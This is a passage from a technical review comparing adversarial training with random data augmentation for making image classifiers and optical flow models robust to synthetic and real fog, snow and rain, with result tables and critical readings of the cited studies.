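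The search can switch between these three attacks because they all change the same pixel values. But a snow attack adjusts the brightness of flakes and a warp adjusts displacements, so the search can't simply switch from one to the other partway through. Training on several weather attacks therefore usually means running each one separately.

There may also be a limit to what any of these objectives can achieve. Suppose a network can tell a lorry from a bus either by its fine outline, which optimised snow can disguise, or by its overall pattern of light and dark, which optimised fog can disguise. A network trained only on snow can rely on the pattern of light and dark, and one trained only on fog can rely on the outline. A network that has to withstand both attacks can't rely on either feature, even though each attack alone was easy to resist.

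*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) is an early study of this problem. It describes the maximum loss, and its results on CIFAR-10 agree with what Kang and colleagues later found for small distortions. Networks trained on two attacks were slightly less accurate than networks trained on either one alone.

A union still allows only one attack per image. Real conditions can combine, as when a camera shakes during a snowfall. A composite attack applies two or more effects in turn:

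x′ = A₂(A₁(x, δ₁), δ₂)

Three effects can be applied in six orders, and the order changes the resulting image. Blurring an image after adding snow smears the flakes, as a shaking camera would, while adding snow after the blur leaves sharp flakes in front of a blurred scene.

Composite training optimises the settings of all the effects together and trains the network on the resulting images. Suppose a network scores "lorry" 1.0 above the next class, and snow can reduce this lead by at most 0.7 and blur by at most 0.6. The network withstands either attack alone, so it passes a test on the union, which applies one attack at a time. If the reductions add up, snow and blur together can lower the lead to −0.3, and the network then misclassifies the image.

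### Joint training in ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues trained networks on the larger of the losses from L∞ noise and one other attack. Adding L∞ noise to L2 noise barely raised the mUAR, probably because the two attacks are similar. They also paired L∞ noise with L1 noise and, separately, with warps. The table compares the UARs of these networks with those of networks trained on one attack at the same size. Higher UARs are better.

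| Attacks and training bounds | On L∞, joint training | On L∞, L∞ training only | On second attack, joint training | On second attack, trained on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2) and L1 (76,500) | 48 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| L∞ (4) and L1 (153,000) | 51 | 72 | 72 | 81 |
| L∞ (8) and L1 (306,000) | 44 | 83 | 62 | 87 |
| L∞ (4) and Elastic (2) | 68 | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| L∞ (8) and Elastic (4) | 35 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
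| L∞ (16) and Elastic (8) | 69 | 89 | 43 | 91 |

Joint training did worse than training on a single attack in every comparison. Networks trained only on L1 noise even scored higher on L∞ noise (50, 54 and 59) than networks trained jointly on L1 and L∞ noise.

The results are better for the smallest pair with Elastic, where one network scored 68 on noise and 63 on warps, only four or five points below the two separate networks. Someone who needs moderate protection against both might reasonably accept that loss, but it is harder to accept the results for larger distortions.

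The networks failed even though they could fit the training images. The next table shows their accuracy in per cent on attacked training images and on attacked images they hadn't seen. The two joint runs differ only in their random seed.

| Training | L∞, training images | L∞, new images | Elastic, training images | Elastic, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (8) only | 81 | 74 | – | – |
| Elastic (4) only | – | – | 88 | 76 |
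| Both, first run | 90 | 35 | 89 | 74 |
| Both, second run | 89 | 47 | 90 | 44 |

The jointly trained networks were about 90% accurate on both attacks in training but much worse on new images, so they had memorised the training images. In a similar run, accuracy on new warped images fell during training while accuracy on the training images kept rising. Kang and colleagues suspect that harder training tasks make this overfitting more likely. A larger network, ResNet-101, was slightly more accurate on new images but still overfitted.

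Accuracy on new warped images also differed by 30 points between the two runs. With so much variation, small differences between joint training methods could easily be due to chance.

None of these pairs included fog or snow. Weather might combine better than noise and warps do, since matched training works so well against it, but that would need testing. More varied training images might also reduce the overfitting, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from a real conflict between the attacks.

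### Perceptual training and variation regularisation

Other methods try to prepare a network for attacks that nobody has listed. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on how different two images look. It estimates this from the hidden layers of an image classifier:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

where φ(x) is the list of values that the hidden layers produce for image x. With only two such values, a change from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) gives a distance of about 0.32. The attack can then change the image in any way that stays within the limit. This limit can allow a one-pixel shift in the side of a lorry, which hardly shows, while ruling out a patch of obvious noise. Heavy fog is plainly visible, however, and a strict limit might rule it out too.

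*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), adds a penalty to adversarial training instead. The penalty, called variation regularisation, grows with how far the attacker can move the network's internal features:

loss = max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

Here h gives the features near the end of the network, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If two attacked versions of a lorry have the features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), the distance between the features is 0.5, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.5.

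The method relies on a link between how far the training attack moves the features and how far an unfamiliar attack does. Suppose the unfamiliar attack can move them at most twice as far as the noise used in training. If training reduces the movement under noise from 0.5 to 0.2, the maximum under the unfamiliar attack falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Dai and colleagues call this kind of rule an expansion function. They trained ResNet-18 networks on pixel noise and found that the penalty generally also improved accuracy under JPEG, elastic and perceptual attacks on CIFAR-10. This suggests that such a link exists for those attacks, but these tests didn't include fog or snow.

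Kaufmann and colleagues tested both methods on 100 classes of ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. UA2 is the average accuracy under the benchmark's eight core attacks.

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞ (8/255) | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2 (4,800/255) | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| Perceptual | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| Perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

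Perceptual training beat L2 training by only 1.2 points of UA2, but it was also 3.4 points more accurate on clean images. Kaufmann and colleagues report a larger gain in their text, where they give the best norm-bounded network's UA2 as 22.6%, but their table lists it as 25.0%. Adding variation regularisation raised UA2 by another 3.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The averages don't show whether the gains include snow, on which the related noise penalty from 2025 had mixed effects.

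### Learned noise, mixed images and more data

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three further approaches on CIFAR-10. One is the meta noise generator, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is a second network that learns to produce training noise that makes the classifier robust to several norm-bounded attacks at once.

PixMix augments training images by randomly mixing them with complex patterns such as fractals. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

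The third approach keeps ordinary adversarial training and adds a diffusion-generated dataset a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| PixMix only | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞ (8/255) | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| L∞ (8/255), TRADES | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞ (8/255), TRADES, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| L2 (1) | 82.3 | 45.8 |
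| Meta noise generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L2 (0.5), generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |

The gain from the meta noise generator depends heavily on the comparison. In their text, Kaufmann and colleagues say it raised UA2 from 21.4%, the best norm-bounded result, to 51.1%. But their tables include an L∞-trained network with 39.8% and an L2-trained network with 45.8%. Compared with the L2-trained network, the generator improves UA2 by 5.3 points and clean accuracy by 6.6 points. That is still a good result, but the UA2 gain is far smaller than the roughly 30 points reported in the text.

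The 21.4% looks doubtful. It belongs to a network that was 95.5% accurate on clean images and is listed as L2-trained with a bound of 2. The L2-trained network in the table had half that bound but was only 82.3% accurate on clean images. A larger bound normally lowers clean accuracy, so the 21.4% baseline was probably trained with a much smaller bound than listed.

Adding PixMix to adversarial training improved both UA2 and clean accuracy. With a bound of 8/255, UA2 rose by 6.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.8 points. With a bound of 4/255, UA2 rose from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. The combination had a higher UA2 than either method alone, although the 15.0% for PixMix alone came from a different network. The mixed images may help by reducing overfitting, but the scores don't test this.

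Ordinary L2 training on generated images isn't designed for unfamiliar attacks, but it matched the meta noise generator's UA2 and was 6.3 points more accurate on clean images. More data might therefore help as much as a more sophisticated objective, and a natural next test would be to combine the two. The average may hide poor results on some attacks, though, as it did for synthetic images in *MultiRobustBench*.

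### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

With ten attack steps, the weather training loop needs eleven forward and backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. Its 90 rounds through the images therefore take about as many passes as 990 rounds of ordinary training. Training on warps with 30 steps needs 31 passes per image, joint training on noise and warps needs 41, and joint training on all eight of Kang and colleagues' attacks would need about 101. Rendering the effects takes extra time, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of their attacks weren't much slower than ordinary pixel noise with the same number of steps.

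Drawing one of the eight attacks at random for each batch would take 13.5 passes per image on average, about an eighth of the computation needed to run them all. The expected loss would still equal the average loss over the attacks. In the earlier example, the loss would be 0.4, 1.1 or 0.7 with equal probability, for an expected value of 0.73. Random drawing can't replace the maximum loss, because finding the worst attack on an image requires running all of them. Fine-tuning an existing robust network, as the 2025 work on calibrated adversarial sampling does, also saves computation by avoiding training from scratch.

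Stronger adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy more. On the full ImageNet, raising the L2 bound from 3 to 5 improved a ResNet-50's UA2 from 12.2% to 13.9% but lowered its clean accuracy from 62.8% to 56.1%, a loss of almost four points for each point gained.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share p of the images a network sees carry one of the eight core attacks and the rest are clean. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall if

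p > (clean accuracy lost) / (clean accuracy lost + UA2 gained)

Compared with standard training, perceptual training with variation regularisation lowers clean accuracy by 19.3 points and raises UA2 by 26.3 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 42% of images are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 18% for L∞ training with PixMix, 14% for the meta noise generator and 1.4% for L2 training on generated images.

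These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally serious, but a car's designers might accept many harmless errors to avoid one missed pedestrian. The thresholds do show how much the trade-off can vary between methods. The method that does best on this measure needs about 50 million generated images, a thousand times the original training set, and each is only 32 pixels wide. The same increase for ImageNet would require more than a billion full-size images.

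## Does optimised training beat random augmentation on synthetic weather?

On test images with computer-generated weather, random augmentation generally does better than adversarial training when the weather is random, but worse when an attacker optimises it. Most of this evidence comes from networks that trained on pixel noise or general image edits. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between a network trained on random fog and one trained on optimised fog from the same renderer. Most of the results also date from 2019 to 2023 and concern ResNet-50, so they may not hold for newer models.

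### Opposite rankings on random and optimised effects

The best-known random method is AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It takes copies of a photograph and alters each with a short chain of simple edits, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colours. It then blends the copies with each other and with the original. The edits and blending weights are random and don't depend on the network's errors.

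Kaufmann and colleagues compared AugMix with adversarial training and two other random methods, DeepAugment and Mixup. DeepAugment distorts an image-processing network with hand-written rules, then passes each photograph through it. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels. In the table, a lower mCE is better. The other two columns give average accuracy in per cent under the benchmark's eight core attacks.

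| Training of ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C | Random versions of the attacks | Optimised attacks (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, L2 noise (5) | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, L∞ noise (8/255) | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

The random methods improved both average-case scores but added only 1 to 3 points under optimised attacks, compared with 12 for L2 training. (The caption of the original table links mCE to accuracy under the optimised attacks, but the figures and the main text link it to the random ones.)

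None of these six networks trained on fog or snow, so the table compares general-purpose augmentation with training on pixel noise. Weather is also a small part of the scores, making up four of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, counting brightness, and one of the eight core attacks.

Some random methods did a little better under optimised attacks. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, reached a UA2 of 6.1% and raised accuracy under optimised snow from 0.1% to 3.0%. L2 training reached 15.4% on the same snow but was much less accurate on clean images, at 56.1% against 78.6% for CutMix.

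Combining random augmentation methods didn't help. A network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had a UA2 of 1.8%, lower than either method alone. That figure comes from a separate table in which the standard network scores 1.0% instead of 1.6%, so the two tables may not be exactly comparable.

### Fog and snow separately

Noise-trained networks have a serious weakness in fog that averages hide. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on L∞ noise, a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNet-152 with extra layers for removing noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities.

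| Network | Fog | Contrast | Snow | Frost | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 45.8 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 5.8 | 7.8 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.4 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 49.1 | 42.8 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 4.6 | 9.3 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 22.1 | 30.9 |

Adversarial training made both networks nearly useless in ordinary random fog. The larger network improved slightly on snow, so the damage isn't a general loss of accuracy. Fog also lowers contrast, and a network trained to ignore small differences in brightness may have little information left to use, which would explain why fog and low contrast cause such similar failures. Fog was also the exception to the benefits of L2 training in ImageNet-UA.

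Random augmentation affects fog and snow differently too. In the 2020 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues tested AugMix and two other methods on optimised weather. One of the other two repaints photographs in the style of paintings, and the other adds Gaussian noise to small patches. Rusak and colleagues list results for the same three methods on ImageNet-C. The first two columns of figures give accuracy in per cent and the last two give UAR scores. Higher is better for both.

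| Training of ResNet-50 | Random fog | Random snow | Optimised fog (UAR) | Optimised snow (UAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 | 33 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Repainted images | 47 | 41 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Patches of noise | 54 | 30 | 23.9 | 10.5 |
| AugMix | 47 | 40 | 28.6 | 24.7 |

AugMix and repainting improved accuracy on random snow by about the same amount, but only AugMix helped much against optimised snow. AugMix hardly changed accuracy in random fog, yet it nearly doubled the score for optimised fog. Gains on random weather are therefore a poor guide to gains on optimised weather. Patches of noise had more consistent effects, helping in both kinds of fog and slightly hurting in both kinds of snow. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different snow renderers and may not have used identical copies of each network.

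AugMix's scores against optimised attacks are still low in absolute terms. A Fog UAR of 28.6 corresponds to a mean accuracy of about 21%, up from 12%, and a Snow UAR of 24.7 corresponds to about 17%, up from 8%. Its mean UAR over the six attacks was 23.2, compared with 50.7 for the best L2-trained network. But AugMix maintained accuracy on clean images, while L2 training lowered it by about ten points.

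### Retraining on random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT, one of the optical flow models they had attacked, with random snow from the same particle renderer they used for the attacks. They added the snow to none, half or all of the training frames from the more realistic version of Sintel. The table shows how far, in pixels, weather then changed the model's output, so lower values are better.

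| Frames with snow in training | Random snow | Optimised snow | Random rain | Optimised rain | Random fog | Optimised fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 9.93 | 3.60 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.91 | 3.76 | 1.66 | 5.96 | 3.52 | 0.93 |
| All | 0.83 | 3.48 | 1.37 | 5.61 | 3.57 | 1.04 |

Training with random snow in half of the frames reduced the effect of random snow by 78% and of optimised snow by 62%. It also reduced the effect of random rain by 54% and of optimised rain by 26%, as rain also consists of small moving particles. It did not help against fog, whose particles are far larger.

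With snow in half the frames, the model also became slightly more accurate in clear conditions. Its average error fell from 1.642 to 1.589 pixels on the simpler version of the Sintel test set and from 3.167 to 3.155 on the more realistic one. Its error rate on KITTI street scenes fell from 5.65% to 5.54%. With snow in every frame, the error on the realistic version rose to 3.384, so the model evidently still needed some clear frames. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since each result appears to come from a single training run.

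Schmalfuss and colleagues present random augmentation as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation. But they didn't train a model on optimised snow, so their experiment can't show which method works better. A model trained on optimised snow might have reduced the 3.76 pixels further, or lost accuracy in clear weather.

The random-weather results come from the Sintel test set, but the optimised-weather results come from 115 frame pairs in the Sintel training set. RAFT had already trained on that set in all three cases, with snow added in two, so the reduction from 9.93 to 3.76 might be smaller on unfamiliar scenes.

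### Random and optimised noise from matched settings

The closest thing to a fair test of the two approaches uses noise instead of weather. Rusak and colleagues started with ResNet-50 networks that had already trained on ImageNet and trained them further in two ways. For random training, they added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. For adversarial noise training, they replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small generator network that learns to raise the classifier's loss:

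min over θ of max over φ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with δ drawn from p_φ and ‖δ‖₂ = ε

Here φ stands for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of noise it produces. The generator draws the noise for every pixel independently, so it can learn a kind of noise but not a pattern tailored to each photograph. With the L2 size fixed, it learns whether changing many pixels slightly or a few pixels strongly does more damage.

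Rusak and colleagues' method lies between random augmentation and ordinary adversarial training, which optimises a separate perturbation for each image. They set ε to 135, the average size of the Gaussian noise that had worked best. In each batch, half of the images stayed clean, 30% got noise from the current generator, and 20% got noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier would stay robust to them. They started a new generator from scratch about three times in each pass through the data.

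Optimised training was clearly better against noise itself, even random Gaussian noise. Before further training, Gaussian noise had to reach a median L2 size of 39.0 to make the network fail. This rose to 74.8 after training on Gaussian noise and to 136.7 after training on optimised noise. Against newly optimised noise, the corresponding figures were 31.8 after Gaussian training and 95.4 after optimised training.

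Much less of this advantage carried over to weather and blur. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C, with the last column averaging the 12 corruptions that aren't noise.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Snow | Frost | Fog | Defocus blur | Motion blur | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33 | 38 | 46 | 39 | 39 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 35 | 44 | 44 | 47 | 43 | 47.1 |
| Optimised noise | 36 | 46 | 44 | 47 | 43 | 47.7 |
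| Optimised noise, current generator only | 34 | 43 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 46.5 |
| Optimised noise, neighbouring pixels linked | 39 | 46 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 40 | 44 | 47 | 48 | 54 | 50.4 |

Optimising the noise added only 0.6 points to the average. Without the noise from earlier generators, optimised training did slightly worse than training with plain Gaussian noise. Its small advantage seems to depend on showing the network a variety of noise, not just the most damaging noise at each moment. Both kinds of training slightly lowered accuracy in fog. AugMix, which uses no such optimisation, had the best average.

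When Rusak and colleagues added repainted images to the training data, optimised noise lost its small advantage over Gaussian noise. With repainted images, optimised noise scored 50.6% over the 12 corruptions and Gaussian noise averaged 50.5% (calculated from their rounded figures). Optimised noise was better on frost (52% against 49%), Gaussian noise was better on fog (57% against 55%), and they tied on snow at 48%. Repainting evidently helped far more with weather than optimising the noise did.

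The two methods also tied on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with similar corruptions, where both averaged 92.4%. Both raised accuracy in fog from 50% to 91%, so noise training can help with fog on very simple images, though it didn't on photographs.

### Optimising richer augmentations

An attacker can do little to imitate weather with noise, so other researchers have optimised broader kinds of image edits. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) built on DeepAugment in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Like DeepAugment, their method, AdA, alters photographs by distorting the weights of an image-processing network, but it uses gradient steps to find the distortion that most increases the classifier's loss.

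The training objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(f_θ(c_{φ+δ}(x)), y) ]

where c is the image-processing network, φ is its original weights, and δ is the change to them. The size of the change in each layer can't exceed a fraction ν of the size of that layer's weights. Calian and colleagues found that ν = 0.015 gave enough variety on CIFAR-10. If a layer's weights have an L2 norm of 20, they can change by at most 0.3. A further check on structural similarity weakens any change that makes the picture too unlike the original. The resulting images mostly show shifts in colour, and some lose fine detail, so they don't look much like snow or rain.

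DeepAugment's random edits and AdA's optimised edits can come from the same two image-processing networks, so comparing the methods comes close to a direct comparison of random and optimised edits. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, AdA combined with earlier methods reached a mean corruption error of 7.83%, compared with 8.11% for DeepAugment and 10.90% for AugMix. The gain over DeepAugment is small, and it doesn't show what optimisation achieves alone because the AdA result also uses the random methods. On ImageNet, a version of AdA with four image-processing networks gave the largest improvement on common corruptions among the models Calian and colleagues tested.

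Perceptual adversarial training did well on UA2, but its error on CIFAR-10-C was 23.51%, more than twice AugMix's. Here again, a method that did well on an optimised test did poorly on a random one. AdA shows that optimised training doesn't have to reduce accuracy on random corruptions. Its edits change colour and texture over large areas, which is closer to what common corruptions do than changing every pixel separately.

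AugMax, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes an even smaller change to a random method. It keeps AugMix's randomly drawn edits but searches for the blending weights that most increase the loss. They reported better results than AugMix on ImageNet-C. They also changed the network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so part of the gain may come from this change.

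Normalisation is also central to AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method trains a network on both clean images and images with adversarial pixel noise, using separate normalisation layers for each. After training, the network uses only the layers for clean images. This improved accuracy on both clean images and ImageNet-C. Ordinary adversarial training usually lowers both, so some of the harm may come from making one set of layers handle two very different kinds of image.

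### Similarity between training and test effects

A simpler explanation for many of these differences is that training helps most with effects that resemble the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie tested this in 2021 by measuring how similar a neural network's representations of augmented and corrupted images were. They found that accuracy tended to be higher when the representations were more similar, and that several augmentation methods did much worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C.

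The noise experiments of Rusak and colleagues fit this finding. When they let the generator link neighbouring pixels in 3 × 3 blocks, the noise formed small blobs that looked a little like snow. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, while accuracy on defocus blur fell from 47% to 44%. They also point out that AugMix's reduction in colours resembles the JPEG damage in ImageNet-C, even though AugMix's designers had removed edits that overlapped with the test. The snow-trained RAFT model is another example, as it improved a lot on snow, less on rain and not at all on fog.

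When an optimised method scores higher, it is hard to tell whether optimisation is the reason. Its search may happen to produce training images that are closer to the test weather, and a different random method could produce the same images with less computation.

In the theory behind AdA, Calian and colleagues assume that the training edits cover every corruption that can occur in the test and never change an image's true label. If test fog has densities up to 0.5, for example, training with densities up to 0.6 covers it, but training with densities up to 0.3 doesn't. The theory also requires unlimited data, a setting of the network's weights that classifies everything correctly and, for AdA, a search that always finds the worst case. Under these conditions, both random and worst-case training reach zero expected error on the test corruptions. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer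 either method when the coverage is good, and it doesn't show which of them learns faster from limited data.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Kang and colleagues have already trained ResNet-50 networks on optimised fog and on optimised snow, but they tested these networks only on optimised attacks. The experiment would need matching networks trained on random fog and snow from the same renderers, with about eleven times as many training steps to equalise the computation. It would then test all the networks on both random and optimised weather. Tests on fog and snow from a second set of renderers, not used in training, would show whether any advantage extends to weather rendered differently.

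## Does optimised training beat random augmentation on real bad weather?

Nobody seems to know yet. A limited search found no study that trained one network on optimised weather and another on random weather, then tested both on photographs of real fog, rain or snow. Two experiments partly address the question. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared these two kinds of training but tested the networks on artificial weather. Zheng and colleagues tested on real weather, but their training images contained colour shifts, rotations and blur instead of fog or snow.

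### Random and optimised weather from one generator

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign in 32 × 32 pixel pictures. A separate generator network added snow or rain to the training pictures, and a code, z, controlled its appearance. They compared three ways of choosing z: a single random draw, the most damaging of ten random draws, and ten steps of PGD. The generator, the classifier and the number of passes through the data were the same for all three. Each network also trained on the clear pictures.

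They limited the training weather to severity level 2 or level 5 and trained five networks per method, each with a different random seed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test weather at level 5, the heaviest.

| Choice of training weather | Snow, trained at level 5 | Rain, trained at level 5 | Rain, trained at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 76.1 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Worst of ten draws | 76.2 | 59.5 | – |
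| PGD | 75.8 | 62.8 | 70.2 |

The methods performed almost equally on snow. On rain, PGD was ahead by about four points at either training level. For the networks trained at level 2, the gap had a p-value of 0.016, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran four such tests, and they picked the level-2 networks because these had done best in the heaviest test rain. A standard correction for four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which the result narrowly misses.

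The training level mattered more than the method. Training at level 2 instead of level 5 raised accuracy in heavy rain by 6.9 points with random draws and by 7.4 points with PGD. Random draws at level 2 beat PGD at level 5, so a researcher who tried only one level for each method could have found either method better.

Networks trained only on clear pictures scored 57.9% in the same rain, so training on random rain at level 5 added just 1.3 points. Adversarial training on L∞ noise lowered accuracy to 54.0%, and AugMix lowered it to 29.7%.

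Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random draws where computation is limited, since PGD needs ten extra steps for every batch. They didn't test whether longer random training would match PGD training.

These results may not hold on real roads, mainly because the test weather is artificial. The test images come from CURE-TSR, which includes real photographs of signs, but its snow and rain are digital effects at five fixed levels. The generator probably learned its weather from the same effects, which would make the training and test images unusually similar.

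Another comparison of ordinary and optimised rain has the same limitation. Zhai and colleagues trained networks to remove rain from pictures, blending several layers of rain into each training image. Some networks were trained on optimised rain from their attack and others on ordinary rain. Those trained on optimised rain restored the pictures better in all four tests, by 0.23 to 0.66 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the clean picture, which means roughly 5% to 14% less squared error.

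All the test images contained synthetic rain. As in Zhai and colleagues' attack tests, the two kinds of rain also seem to have come from different renderers, which could explain some of the benefit.

### Training guided by a model's errors

In *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024) trained networks on clear street scenes from Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. For training, they used 24 simple edits that lighten or darken a colour channel; shift, shear or rotate the picture; blur it; or add noise.

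Their method adapts the edits to the network's weaknesses.

1. At four points during training, apply each edit at various strengths and measure how the network's mIoU changes.
2. Choose several strengths for each edit, placing more of them where the mIoU falls quickly.
3. For each training image, pick one of the edits, or none, with equal probability.
4. Pick a strength with a probability proportional to the square of the network's mIoU at that strength.

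If the network scores 60% under mild blur and 30% under strong blur, step 4 picks the mild blur four times as often. The method therefore looks for weak points but then favours the easier images, which is nearly the opposite of a worst-case search. (The caption of the paper's overview figure says that harder levels come up more often, but the formula and the main text say otherwise.)

Zheng and colleagues also trained a version that applied the edits uniformly, without measuring the network's weaknesses. The table gives the mIoU of both versions in per cent.

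| Test images | Uniform edits | Guided edits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| Cityscapes with the 24 edits | 52.9 | 58.4 |
| Cityscapes with ImageNet-C effects | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| ACDC (real) | 27.1 | 26.3 |

Guided training did better on all three tests with Cityscapes images, by as much as 5.5 points, but slightly worse on real photographs. By another measure, average accuracy per class, it did better on ACDC as well (43.8% against 41.0%). Neither version clearly wins there, and the paper gives no spread between training runs. (Some of its tables swap the headings of these two measures. A class's IoU can't be higher than its accuracy, so the smaller figure must be the mIoU.)

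The ACDC average also includes night scenes, which can hide the effect of weather, so the next table gives the mIoU for each condition. "Standard recipe" means the best training settings that the software's maintainers had published for this network.

| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and cropping only | 22.9 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| AugMix | 32.7 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 10.9 | 22.2 |
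| AutoAugment | 35.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 15.5 | 26.9 |
| Standard recipe | 47.1 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 8.5 | 25.8 |
| Guided edits | 48.6 | 34.5 | 29.9 | 9.2 | 26.3 |

AutoAugment, which learns its mix of edits in advance, has the highest overall score only because it does well at night. In fog, it scores 13 points lower than guided training. Zheng and colleagues don't give separate weather scores for the uniform version, so its small overall lead over guided training could also come from night scenes.

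The network in the first row is a weak baseline because it scored only 35.7% on clear Cityscapes images, about half the score of the network trained with the standard recipe. Guided training scored 1.5 points higher than the standard recipe in fog, 1.9 points higher in rain and barely higher in snow.

These results show that an advantage on synthetic tests can disappear on real photographs, even when both versions use the same network and the same edits. They give no reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to fail on real weather, because the method isn't adversarial training in the usual sense.

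### What the real test sets can show

Several public datasets contain images with real bad weather or blur. They differ in the task they are used to test and in whether they include clear images for comparison.

| Collection | Contents | Use and main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night | Segmentation by condition, with clear views of the same places from separate drives |
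| Foggy Zurich, Foggy Driving | Road scenes in fog | Segmentation in fog, but few labelled images |
| Seeing Through Fog | Driving data from cameras, lidar and radar | Detection when weather affects several sensors at once |
| BDD100K | A large collection of US driving scenes with weather tags | Detection in rain and snow, but on different roads from the clear scenes |
| DAWN | Traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand | Detection in severe weather, without matching clear pictures |
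| RTTS | Hazy outdoor photographs | Detection of people and vehicles in haze, without matching clear pictures |
| Real Blurry Images | Photographs with natural blur | Classification of blurred objects, without matching sharp pictures |

A low score on one of these collections can have causes other than weather. Suppose a detector scores 70 on clear city streets and 50 on foggy country roads. If it scores 58 on the same country roads in clear weather, fog accounts for 8 points of the 20-point drop and the change of place accounts for the other 12.

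Time of day and traffic can mislead in the same way. Fog is common in the early morning, when the light is low and there may be fewer pedestrians. Rain leaves reflections on the road after it stops falling, and snow covers lane markings and kerbs. The reflections and snow cover are real effects of the weather, but a renderer that only draws streaks or flakes doesn't prepare a network for them.

Labels are less reliable in poor visibility too. Suppose fog hides 20 of 100 lorries from the labellers, and two detectors each find 75 of the 80 labelled lorries. If the first detector also finds 10 of the hidden lorries, they count as false positives. Its precision is 75/85, or 88%, while the second detector's is 100%. A clear photograph of the same place can help labellers with roads and buildings, but not with vehicles that have since moved.

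Testing two training methods on the same photographs removes some of these problems, because the places and labels are the same for both networks. It still doesn't show why one network did better. If optimised training raises a score from 45 to 48 in fog and from 60 to 63 on clear pictures of the same roads, it has probably improved the network in general, without making it especially resistant to fog.

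### Whether synthetic tests can stand in for real weather

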